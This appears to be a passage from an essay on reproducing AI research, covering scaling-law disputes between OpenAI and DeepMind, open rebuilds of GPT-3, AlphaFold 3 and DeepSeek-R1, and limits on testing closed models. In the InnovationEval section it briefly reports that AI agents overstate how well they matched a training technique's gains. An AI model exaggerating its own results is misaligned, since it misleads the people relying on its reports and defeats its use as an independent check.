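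GPT-5.5 looked at the original figure and scored each attempt against five criteria. The same model had written much of Faraday's code and was one of the systems compared with it, so its blind spots could have affected the scores. Falck and colleagues checked its ratings against 117 rankings by 20 human experts, who also preferred Faraday where GPT-5.5 rated it higher. The papers were famous, so the models may also have seen the results during training, which would be another form of leakage. Falck and colleagues examine this possibility.

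A more basic problem is that two of the five criteria reward an agent for matching the original figure and supporting the original claim. This makes sense for training because the researchers chose papers they had reason to trust. But if a published result were false, an agent that repeated the experiment correctly would lose points on both criteria. A good replicator has to be willing to disagree with the paper, and these tasks give it little practice at that. When an agent disagrees, people have to work out whether the paper or the agent is wrong, a difficulty Collins described for gravitational-wave detectors.

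Replicating a paper is easier than making the discovery, since the paper describes what to do. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the harder task with InnovationEval. Without seeing the original paper, AI agents had to find their own way to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is no. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They warn in the subtitle that an AI system "will claim otherwise". This matters for replication too, because a replicator that exaggerates its success is of little use as a check.

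Two other tests support the same conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describe one in which their team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The researchers who wrote the originals rejected both of the resulting papers. They knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents had also dropped promising ideas early and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, report a broader test, in which agents try to improve on a working baseline in 45 tasks. The strongest model closed 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which may be unattainable. On tasks about pre-training, the first stage in building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

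## Two laboratories' scaling laws for language models

Pre-training, where the agents in RSI Bench made the least progress, is also the stage where reruns become expensive. A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so its researchers choose the settings by experimenting on smaller models. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published advice on one of the most important choices, how large to make the model. Several developers then built very large models broadly in line with this advice. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, a rival laboratory, published their own experiments, which showed that such models were much too large for the amount of text they had been trained on.

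### Splitting a fixed budget

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the model's size and the amount of training text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

Developers often know in advance how much computing they can afford. For each token, a model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to adjust the model. The total is therefore roughly

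C = 6ND

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If *C* is fixed, a model twice as large can learn from only half as much text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported OpenAI's results for models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the computing used for training, which leaves C^0.27 for the text, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By this rule, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

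They also warned that their formulas start to contradict one another at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, a scale they described as many orders of magnitude away. A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and reported that training it took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about a third of that figure.

DeepMind's answer came from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the best split in three ways:

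1. They trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the model with the lowest loss at each amount of computing.
2. They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each.
3. They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against OpenAI's 0.73. Model size and text should therefore grow about equally, and a common rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula for computing gives C = 120N², so

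N = √(C/120)

For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations, this gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI had used 175 billion parameters and 0.3 trillion tokens. The same calculation for other large models of the time gives similar results.

| Model | As trained | Tokens per parameter | Same computing at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters, 0.30 trillion tokens | 1.7 | 51 billion, 1.0 trillion |
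| Gopher | 280 billion, 0.30 trillion | 1.1 | 65 billion, 1.3 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion, 0.27 trillion | 0.5 | 85 billion, 1.7 trillion |

Gopher was DeepMind's own model, so Hoffmann and colleagues were correcting their laboratory's practice as well as OpenAI's advice.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind could afford to test the new law at full scale. Its researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing as Gopher had used, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects.

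The comparison was imperfect because the team had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. These changes alone lowered the loss in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran a better-controlled comparison with 10²¹ operations, about a six-hundredth of Chinchilla's computing. They trained a 4.74-billion-parameter model, about the size OpenAI's law recommended, and a 2.80-billion-parameter model, about the size their own law recommended. The smaller model reached the lower loss. They acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none in between.

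Other developers with large budgets then obtained similar results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites the PaLM 2 report from Google, which also found that text and parameters should grow at about the same rate. The paper also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the two should grow roughly in proportion, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality text.

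### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, explained the difference between the two results. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. OpenAI's team had used one long schedule for every model and recorded the loss along the way. The learning rate was still high at the early readings, so the loss was worse than a run planned to be that short would have reached. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

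Two later studies tested this explanation with small models and found that it accounted for little of the gap. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) pointed instead to how OpenAI's team had counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers the model can process. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they are about half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters.

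Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 models in OpenAI's range of sizes, leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the version of the formula, close to OpenAI's 0.73. The simulation assumes that DeepMind's formula is correct, so it can show that the two results are compatible but not which is right. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

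Porian, Wortsman and colleagues gathered much more new evidence in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). Most of them worked at universities, and their largest model had 901 million parameters. In more than 900 training runs, they reproduced OpenAI's result and then changed one thing at a time. The figure to compare with the first row is 0.88, the exponent OpenAI got from its data before applying the correction that produced 0.73.

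| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.84 |
| Counting the computing used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate over each run, as DeepMind advised | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no lowering of the rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Leaving it out understated the amount of computing by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up mattered because it lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best run for some small models, so they needed extra text to get past it. This made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with the budget, and the best model size seem to grow quickly.

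Porian and colleagues knew which exponent DeepMind had found, and their last change brought them almost exactly to it, so the bandwagon effect that Laymon and Franklin described could have influenced their result. But the changes to the warm-up and the optimiser also substantially lowered the loss of the small models, which is a reason to make them regardless of the exponent. The same sequence of changes on a second body of text ended at an exponent of 0.52.

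They also released their code, data and trained models, so others can check each step.

### Recovering the data from a figure

DeepMind's own analysis contained a mistake, and an outside group found it without training any models. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, wanted to repeat the third estimate, which rests on the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and the text become. The other two terms shrink as the numbers of parameters and tokens increase. The best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β).

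Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the losses from DeepMind's runs, so they estimated them from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. Each point was a run, with the model's size on one axis, the amount of computing on the other and the loss shown by colour. They converted the plot into a format that lists each point's position and colour as numbers. They then matched the colours to the scale beside the plot, which has 256 shades and therefore gives the loss to within about 0.01. This gave them data for 245 of the 400 or more runs. They set aside five with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the other 240.

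| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent *a* for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| 80% interval for *a* | 0.454 to 0.455 | about 0.05 wide |
| Tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's interval was about 50 times narrower than the refit's. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval that narrow would need about 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the refit used, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

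The third estimate, 70 tokens per parameter, also conflicted with the model DeepMind had built, because Chinchilla used 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that this method recommended smaller models than the other two. They attributed the difference to a slight curve in the data and to the fit giving less weight to small runs. Their explanation was plausible enough that the mistake remained in the paper for two years.

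After Epoch published its first version in April 2024, Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, confirmed the cause. The fitting program improves its estimates in steps and stops when another step would make little difference. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look small, so the program stopped too early. It also stopped too early each time the team repeated the fit on resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting points and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

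Besiroglu and colleagues also found a smaller problem. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file give 0.2849. Rounding makes the last term of the formula about 13% too large for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

The reanalysis strengthened the original claim, since all three estimates now favour about 20 tokens per parameter. But the estimates rest on overlapping sets of runs, so their agreement cannot rule out a fault in the runs themselves. The fitting may also have further problems. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how hard it is to estimate scaling laws, cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the second method.

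The refitted formula also gives a rough estimate of how much extra computing the oversized models used. With GPT-3's parameters and tokens, the predicted loss is about 2.01, and with 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens it is about 1.99. That difference is more significant than it looks because most of the loss cannot be removed. With the better split, OpenAI could have reached 2.01 with about 40% less computing. These figures are approximate because GPT-3 differed from DeepMind's models in its design and training text.

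### Whether a rival could correct a scaling law now

DeepMind could check OpenAI's advice because OpenAI had published it in detail, along with the size of GPT-3 and the amount of text it was trained on. Like the laboratories that looked for element 118, DeepMind also had a use for the answer, and it chose to publish its findings. A laboratory that made a similar discovery today could keep quiet and save a large part of its next training budget while its rivals kept making the mistake.

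Public research in 2025 and 2026 still depends heavily on the two old papers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes DeepMind's formula as the basis for how researchers apply scaling laws to pre-training today. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests its methods on the same 245 runs, four years after DeepMind's paper. It uses data read from the colours in one of that paper's figures and allows for errors in the reading. It is hard to find a comparable study from 2025 or 2026 in which a frontier laboratory reports scaling experiments for its own current models, though one may exist, perhaps as part of a longer technical report.

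Published studies can also be hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the papers often left out details needed to replicate their conclusions.

Outsiders can still do the part of the work that needs less computation. Porian and colleagues recovered DeepMind's exponent by comparing models at compute budgets of up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 23,000 times less than Chinchilla's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully tuned models with only a few million parameters also follow scaling laws, but warns that researchers must extrapolate from them with care. Studies like these might well have exposed the faults in OpenAI's law without DeepMind's help, though they could not have shown that a 70-billion-parameter model would beat one four times its size.

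It would also be harder now to tell that a developer had made a mistake. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text to make them cheaper to run. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or 9,000 tokens per parameter. An outsider who didn't know the purpose of that ratio might take it for a serious error. For most closed models, neither the size nor the amount of text is public, so outsiders could not compile a table like the one for GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

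At the largest scales, the best split of computation between model size and training data is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, their refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ operations, that means a model with about 0.6 trillion to 2 trillion parameters. More small runs would narrow the estimated range, but this would help only if the formula still holds at that size, and only a developer that trains models of that size can test whether it does.

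## Closed models rebuilt in the open

Outsiders can test whether a company's published description of a model is enough to get the same result by trying to train a comparable model themselves. Outside groups have tried this for GPT-3, whose parameters OpenAI never released; AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published without its code; and DeepSeek-R1, whose maker released the parameters but not the training data. The rebuilds mostly came close, but the builders found it harder to explain the remaining differences.

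### Two attempts at GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and main settings in 2020 and sold access to the model, but it did not release the parameters or training text. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a rebuild by Meta's AI laboratory. OPT-175B had as many parameters as GPT-3, 175 billion, and mostly the same settings. Meta's researchers had to assemble their own training text, about 180 billion tokens of books, news, web pages and Reddit conversations.

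Training took about two months on 992 graphics processors (GPUs). Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss shot up, they returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update, switched to a simpler optimiser and back again, and installed a newer version of the training software partway through. Meta published the team's logbook, which describes these decisions in detail.

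On 16 standard language tests, OPT roughly matched GPT-3's published scores on ten and fell short on three. The shortfall on one of the three, MultiRC, may come from the testing rather than the model, because Zhang and colleagues at Meta could not reproduce OpenAI's published score when they tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. OPT was much better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.76 against 0.35 in one version of the test. The researchers suspected that the Reddit conversations in OPT's training data had taught it more about hate speech, and that OpenAI had added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 it sold, but they could not check what OpenAI had done.

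The other rebuild came from BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers who trained a 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer. They wanted a model that worked in many languages, so instead of copying GPT-3 exactly, they trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The run went more smoothly than Meta's, with one or two GPU failures a week and a single sudden rise in the loss. On HELM, a set of English tests that Stanford researchers ran on many models, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than OPT.

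A researcher's blog post, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), is harsher. It calls OPT and BLOOM failures because they didn't match the scores in OpenAI's paper. But the post also compares them with later versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The HELM results suggest that OPT and BLOOM were only slightly behind the original GPT-3, at least in English.

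The post lists plausible causes for the gap:

- OpenAI filtered its web text with a program that recognised high-quality writing, and neither OPT nor BLOOM used such a filter.
- OPT's training text still contained many duplicates, and BLOOM's contained too much from academic data sets.
- Meta's engineers changed the settings repeatedly during the run.
- BLOOM had an extra processing step after its first layer.

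Nobody could test this list of suspected causes, and the last one shows why. The BLOOM team had added the step because it made training more stable in an earlier trial with 104 billion parameters, even though it made small models worse at answering without examples. Before the final run, the team also switched to a number format that can store a wider range of values, which may have made the step unnecessary. Finding out would have required training the model again without it. The final run used about 1.1 million GPU-hours, so testing six suspected causes one at a time would have taken about 6.5 million, even without repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. Porian and colleagues could trace the disagreement over scaling laws because their models were small enough to train more than 900 times.

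Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier developers left changes made during training out of their papers because they could not afford to test them either. If so, OpenAI may not know exactly why GPT-3 turned out as it did. The rebuilds still confirmed OpenAI's main finding, that a very large model trained on general text can do many tasks after seeing a few examples.

### AlphaFold 3 and a test that everyone can use

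Proteins work by binding to other molecules, and many drugs work by binding to proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the DNA, RNA or small molecules attached to it. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, but researchers could use the model only through a website. Within an hour, structural biologists were emailing one another in protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* (2024). Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, said of the paper's claims, "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." She and others sent the journal a letter, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), that eventually had more than 1,000 signatures.

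People gave different reasons for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. DeepMind said that the website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief instead appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns, according to ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*.

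DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and released it on 11 November 2024, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Anyone can download the code, but only academic researchers can request the parameters. The terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) restrict both the parameters and the model's predictions to non-commercial use, so drug companies still had a reason to want a rebuild.

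Several groups were already working from the published description. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies may use freely. The dispute over AlphaFold 3 had spurred their work, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Protenix, and an academic consortium built OpenFold3.

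These groups could measure how close they had come more reliably than the GPT-3 rebuilders could. Biologists determine protein structures in the laboratory with X-rays and electron microscopes, and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A typical test uses the archive in four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date, and train the models only on structures that were public before it. For AlphaFold 3 and several rebuilds, this was 30 September 2021.
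2. Collect structures that appeared later and are not close copies of earlier ones.
3. Give every model the same protein sequences and binding molecules, and ask for the shape.
4. Compare each prediction with the measured structure.

For a small molecule in a protein's binding pocket, the usual measure is

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)/n)

where d₁ to dₙ are the distances between the predicted and measured positions of its *n* atoms, once the two pockets are lined up. A prediction counts as correct if this is less than 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. Anyone can score AlphaFold 3's predictions this way without seeing its parameters, and the right answers come from laboratories that had no part in building any of the models.

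The test needs only a common procedure. *Benchmarking TCR–pMHC structure prediction* used the same procedure to test 13 models, including AlphaFold 3 through its public website, on the receptors that immune cells use to recognise infected cells. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) lists a shared data set called Runs N' Poses, with predictions from AlphaFold 3 and five rebuilds or their successors. The data set also records how similar each test case is to the training structures, so analysts can check whether a model does well only on the similar cases.

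Such checks matter because a model can memorize a structure without learning why the molecules bind. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes experiments in which researchers gave AlphaFold 3 altered versions of proteins, replacing the parts that hold a drug in place. The model still tended to put the drug in the same site.

The builders of Boltz-1 found little difference between their model, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3. In *Boltz-1* they report a slight overall lead for AlphaFold 3, probably because it had extra training data for RNA and DNA, but the differences for pairs of proteins and for small molecules were within the margin of error. All three often predicted physically impossible shapes. The share of predictions that passed every physical check was:

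| Model | Passed all physical checks |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 58% |
| Boltz-1 | 43% |
| Chai-1 | about 27% |
| Boltz-1x, which steers predictions towards possible shapes | 97% |

Outside testers found a clearer gap in some areas. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* generated 100 structures per case with each model and found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and immune-cell receptors. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found that the newer Boltz-2 was more accurate than Boltz-1 but still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. However, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review, claims that Boltz-2 is notably better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. That claim remains open because the first study's antibody test did not include Boltz-2.

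The rebuilds copy AlphaFold 3's design and are trained on the same archive, so they may fail in the same places. *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions* suggests this happens with binding sites away from a protein's main one.

### DeepSeek-R1's missing recipe

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and a paper explaining the method, but not the training data or code.

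The most striking part of the paper concerned R1-Zero, an experimental version. DeepSeek's researchers started from a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, each of which earned a reward *r*. The training program then made each answer more or less likely in proportion to

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (spread of the rewards in the group)

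Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With this method, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

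Within days, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that learned a number game, for less than $30 of computing. In March, a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran a stronger test. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also tried. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the AIME with this model, but the ByteDance team got only 30% when they followed the published method. They then added their own changes one by one, such as removing problems on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, and reached 50%.

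This result shows that the published description left out details that mattered. The team could look for those details because it only had to repeat the last stage of training on an existing model, whereas BigScience would have had to start again from nothing. The changes it found work, but they are not necessarily the ones DeepSeek used. The test is also small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the difference between 47% and 50% is one problem.

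Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore and their colleagues corrected part of DeepSeek's interpretation of R1-Zero. DeepSeek had described an "aha moment" during reinforcement learning, when the model began to stop and reconsider its answers. The researchers found that the model sometimes did this before reinforcement learning began. They could check because DeepSeek had also released the parameters of the model from before that training.

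In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper after review by eight experts, along with their reports and DeepSeek's replies. Few widely used language models had been through this process. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety. It also put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, in addition to roughly $6 million for the model it was based on. The review gave outsiders a better description of the work, but it did not lead DeepSeek to release the missing data and code.

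### Learning from another model's answers

The reviewers also asked whether DeepSeek had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI had claimed. This technique is called distillation, and the same question affects every recent rebuild. DeepSeek's researchers replied that they had not copied OpenAI's reasoning to train R1. They acknowledged that the earlier model had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly.

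Distillation can produce a good model cheaply, but the result is not an independent check on the original. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts of R1. One of its first products was a collection of 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1 itself. A model trained on those solutions can show that R1's reasoning is useful for teaching other models, but it cannot show that R1's own training method works, because it was not trained with that method.

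Distillation also makes agreement between models less informative. Suppose two models each get 10% of true-or-false questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be wrong on 1% of questions and both right on 81%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose the second model learned from the first and simply repeats its answer on half of the questions. They will both be wrong on

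0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

of questions and both right on 85.5%. When they agree, they will be wrong about 6% of the time, five times as often. The numbers are invented, but a real student might copy much more than half.

Keeping chatbot text out of training data has become harder. BLOOM's web text came from a February 2021 snapshot, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Meta collected OPT's news stories up to September 2021. A developer who collects web pages today will also collect a lot of chatbot text, even unintentionally. The problem is smaller for groups rebuilding AlphaFold 3, because they can train and test on laboratory measurements, although some also train on structures that earlier models predicted.

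### Fully open models

Researchers who want to know everything that went into a model can build one in the open from the start. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is often not enough, because developers of "open" models often withhold the training data and details of later training (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*).

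Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, define the alternative strictly. They represent how a model is made as a network, in which the points are data sets and models and the links are the computations that turn one into another. A model is "fully open and sovereign" if everything upstream of it is public and nothing depends on proprietary parts. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen would fail this test even if its builders published all their own work, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. Lin and colleagues admit that they have to stop tracing somewhere, so they accept widely used public text collections as a starting point without examining how each web page came to exist.

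Three projects from 2025 produced general language models that come close to this standard:

- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has up to 32 billion parameters. The institute released its training text, code, training records and many intermediate copies of the model. It put the cost of the largest version at about $2.75 million, for 1,024 GPUs running for 56 days at $2 an hour each.
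- Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, has up to 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers excluded websites whose owners had asked not to have their text used for AI. Training took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $12 million at the same price.
- Marin, led by researchers at Stanford University, publishes its experiments as they happen. Researchers announce what they plan to test before running it, which makes it harder to hide a failed run. The team's 32-billion-parameter model had sudden rises in its loss, as OPT did, and the team changed the model's design partway through training.

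More recently, Lin's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada has trained a family of much smaller models called Gaggle, using only a handful of GPUs and no help from another model. The models only judge how relevant a document is to a search, so the whole process is cheap enough for another university group to repeat. Lin's group released everything needed to do so.

Even a complete release rarely lets outsiders rebuild exactly the same model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the reasons. The result depends on the random seed, the order in which many processors finish their work, the versions of the software and the type of hardware. The order matters because computers round numbers as they add them. In a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives exactly 100 million, so

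(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

but

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

GPUs add up millions of numbers in whatever order they become available, and the order affects how the sum is rounded. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so the gap between two runs grows.

Training can be repeated exactly with enough care. Hatta cites a study that reproduced seven models exactly, including a commercial one, by recording the random choices in the original run, replaying them and replacing the GPU operations that gave varying results. For large language models, the main obstacle is the cost of training again. An outsider can reduce that cost by starting from one of Olmo 3's intermediate copies and repeating a small part of the run. Repeating 1% of it would cost about $27,500 at the institute's price. This would not verify the other 99%, but a developer who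 did not know which part an outsider would choose would have a reason to describe the whole run accurately.

Developers can't afford to repeat their largest training runs with different random seeds, so people who rebuild a model rarely know how much results vary by chance. A gap of a point or two on a benchmark between OPT and GPT-3 might have been due to chance alone.

### How far behind the frontier

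The most capable models are still closed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, although the size of the gap depends on the tests. Fully open models lag further. In the Allen Institute's comparison with open-weight models of about the same size, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored close to Alibaba's Qwen3, which was seven months older. The leading open-weight models are also much larger than the fully open ones. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest Apertus model.

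Lin and colleagues think it would be unreasonable for their group to compete with the leading companies in every area. They expect early versions of their search system to combine their own models with a proprietary one that coordinates the work. Researchers can still use a fully open model to test general claims about training, such as whether a technique helps, but not claims about what happens only in models many times its size.

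The short lag of open-weight models is also weak evidence that their developers could have caught up independently. If some of these developers train their models on answers from the leading closed models, part of their progress depends on those models and would slow if the companies behind them stopped selling access.

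## What outsiders can measure on a closed frontier model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their closed models, so anyone with an account can test them without rebuilding them. Nobody outside CDF could ever test its detector this way. But the models' customers only send text and get text back, so they learn little about what happens in between. Developers let a few selected testers see more, and in 2026 some of those testers began working inside the companies' offices.

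### Versions, credit and withheld information

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine which conclusions a researcher can safely draw from a closed model. They define a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, as ChatGPT does in a browser. They identify three problems they call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

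A researcher may not be able to test the same model twice, because developers update their models, sometimes without announcing it. In one study that Michaelov and colleagues cite, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected at the time that the original test contained only prime numbers. A model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would therefore appear to have lost the ability to recognise primes, even though it never had that ability. Nobody can now check this for GPT-3.5, because neither version is still available.

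Developers could solve much of this by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving some assurance that version labels are accurate. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all of this. They advise researchers to report the version and date of each test, so readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour.

Credit is a problem because a closed model comes wrapped in other software. The developer may add hidden instructions in front of the user's question, filter the answer, or let the model use a web search or a calculator. Suppose the model alone solves a share *m* of the problems in a test, and the surrounding software rescues a share *r* of its failures. The outsider measures

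score = m + (1 − m)r

An outsider who sees only a system's overall score can't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the software around it. A system scores 80% if its model solves 60% of tasks alone and the software fixes half of the failures, but also if the model solves 75% and the software fixes a fifth of the failures. Meta's researchers faced this problem when they tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service.

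Finally, developers withhold information that many tests need. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but a closed service returns mostly the finished text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. A model that has learned how the physical world works should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most probable word. Researchers need the probabilities to check this. Asking the model which sentence makes more sense is a different test, and it probably favours larger models with more training in answering questions.

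Michaelov and colleagues summarise which scientific aims each kind of model can serve:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if someone solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if someone solves the versioning and credit problems | Yes |
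| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if someone solves all three | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, though it may also need the training data or code |

A closed model is good enough when the evidence doesn't depend on continued access to it. For example, a computer-checked mathematical proof remains valid after the developer retires the model that wrote it.

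The verdict on evaluation and comparison is harsh, since most people test closed models for those purposes. Michaelov and colleagues concede that researchers studying how AI affects the public should use the products the public uses. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can also ignore the credit problem, because it will use the whole product. The problem matters when someone explains a score by how the developer designed or trained the model, as developers often do.

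### One model, several scores

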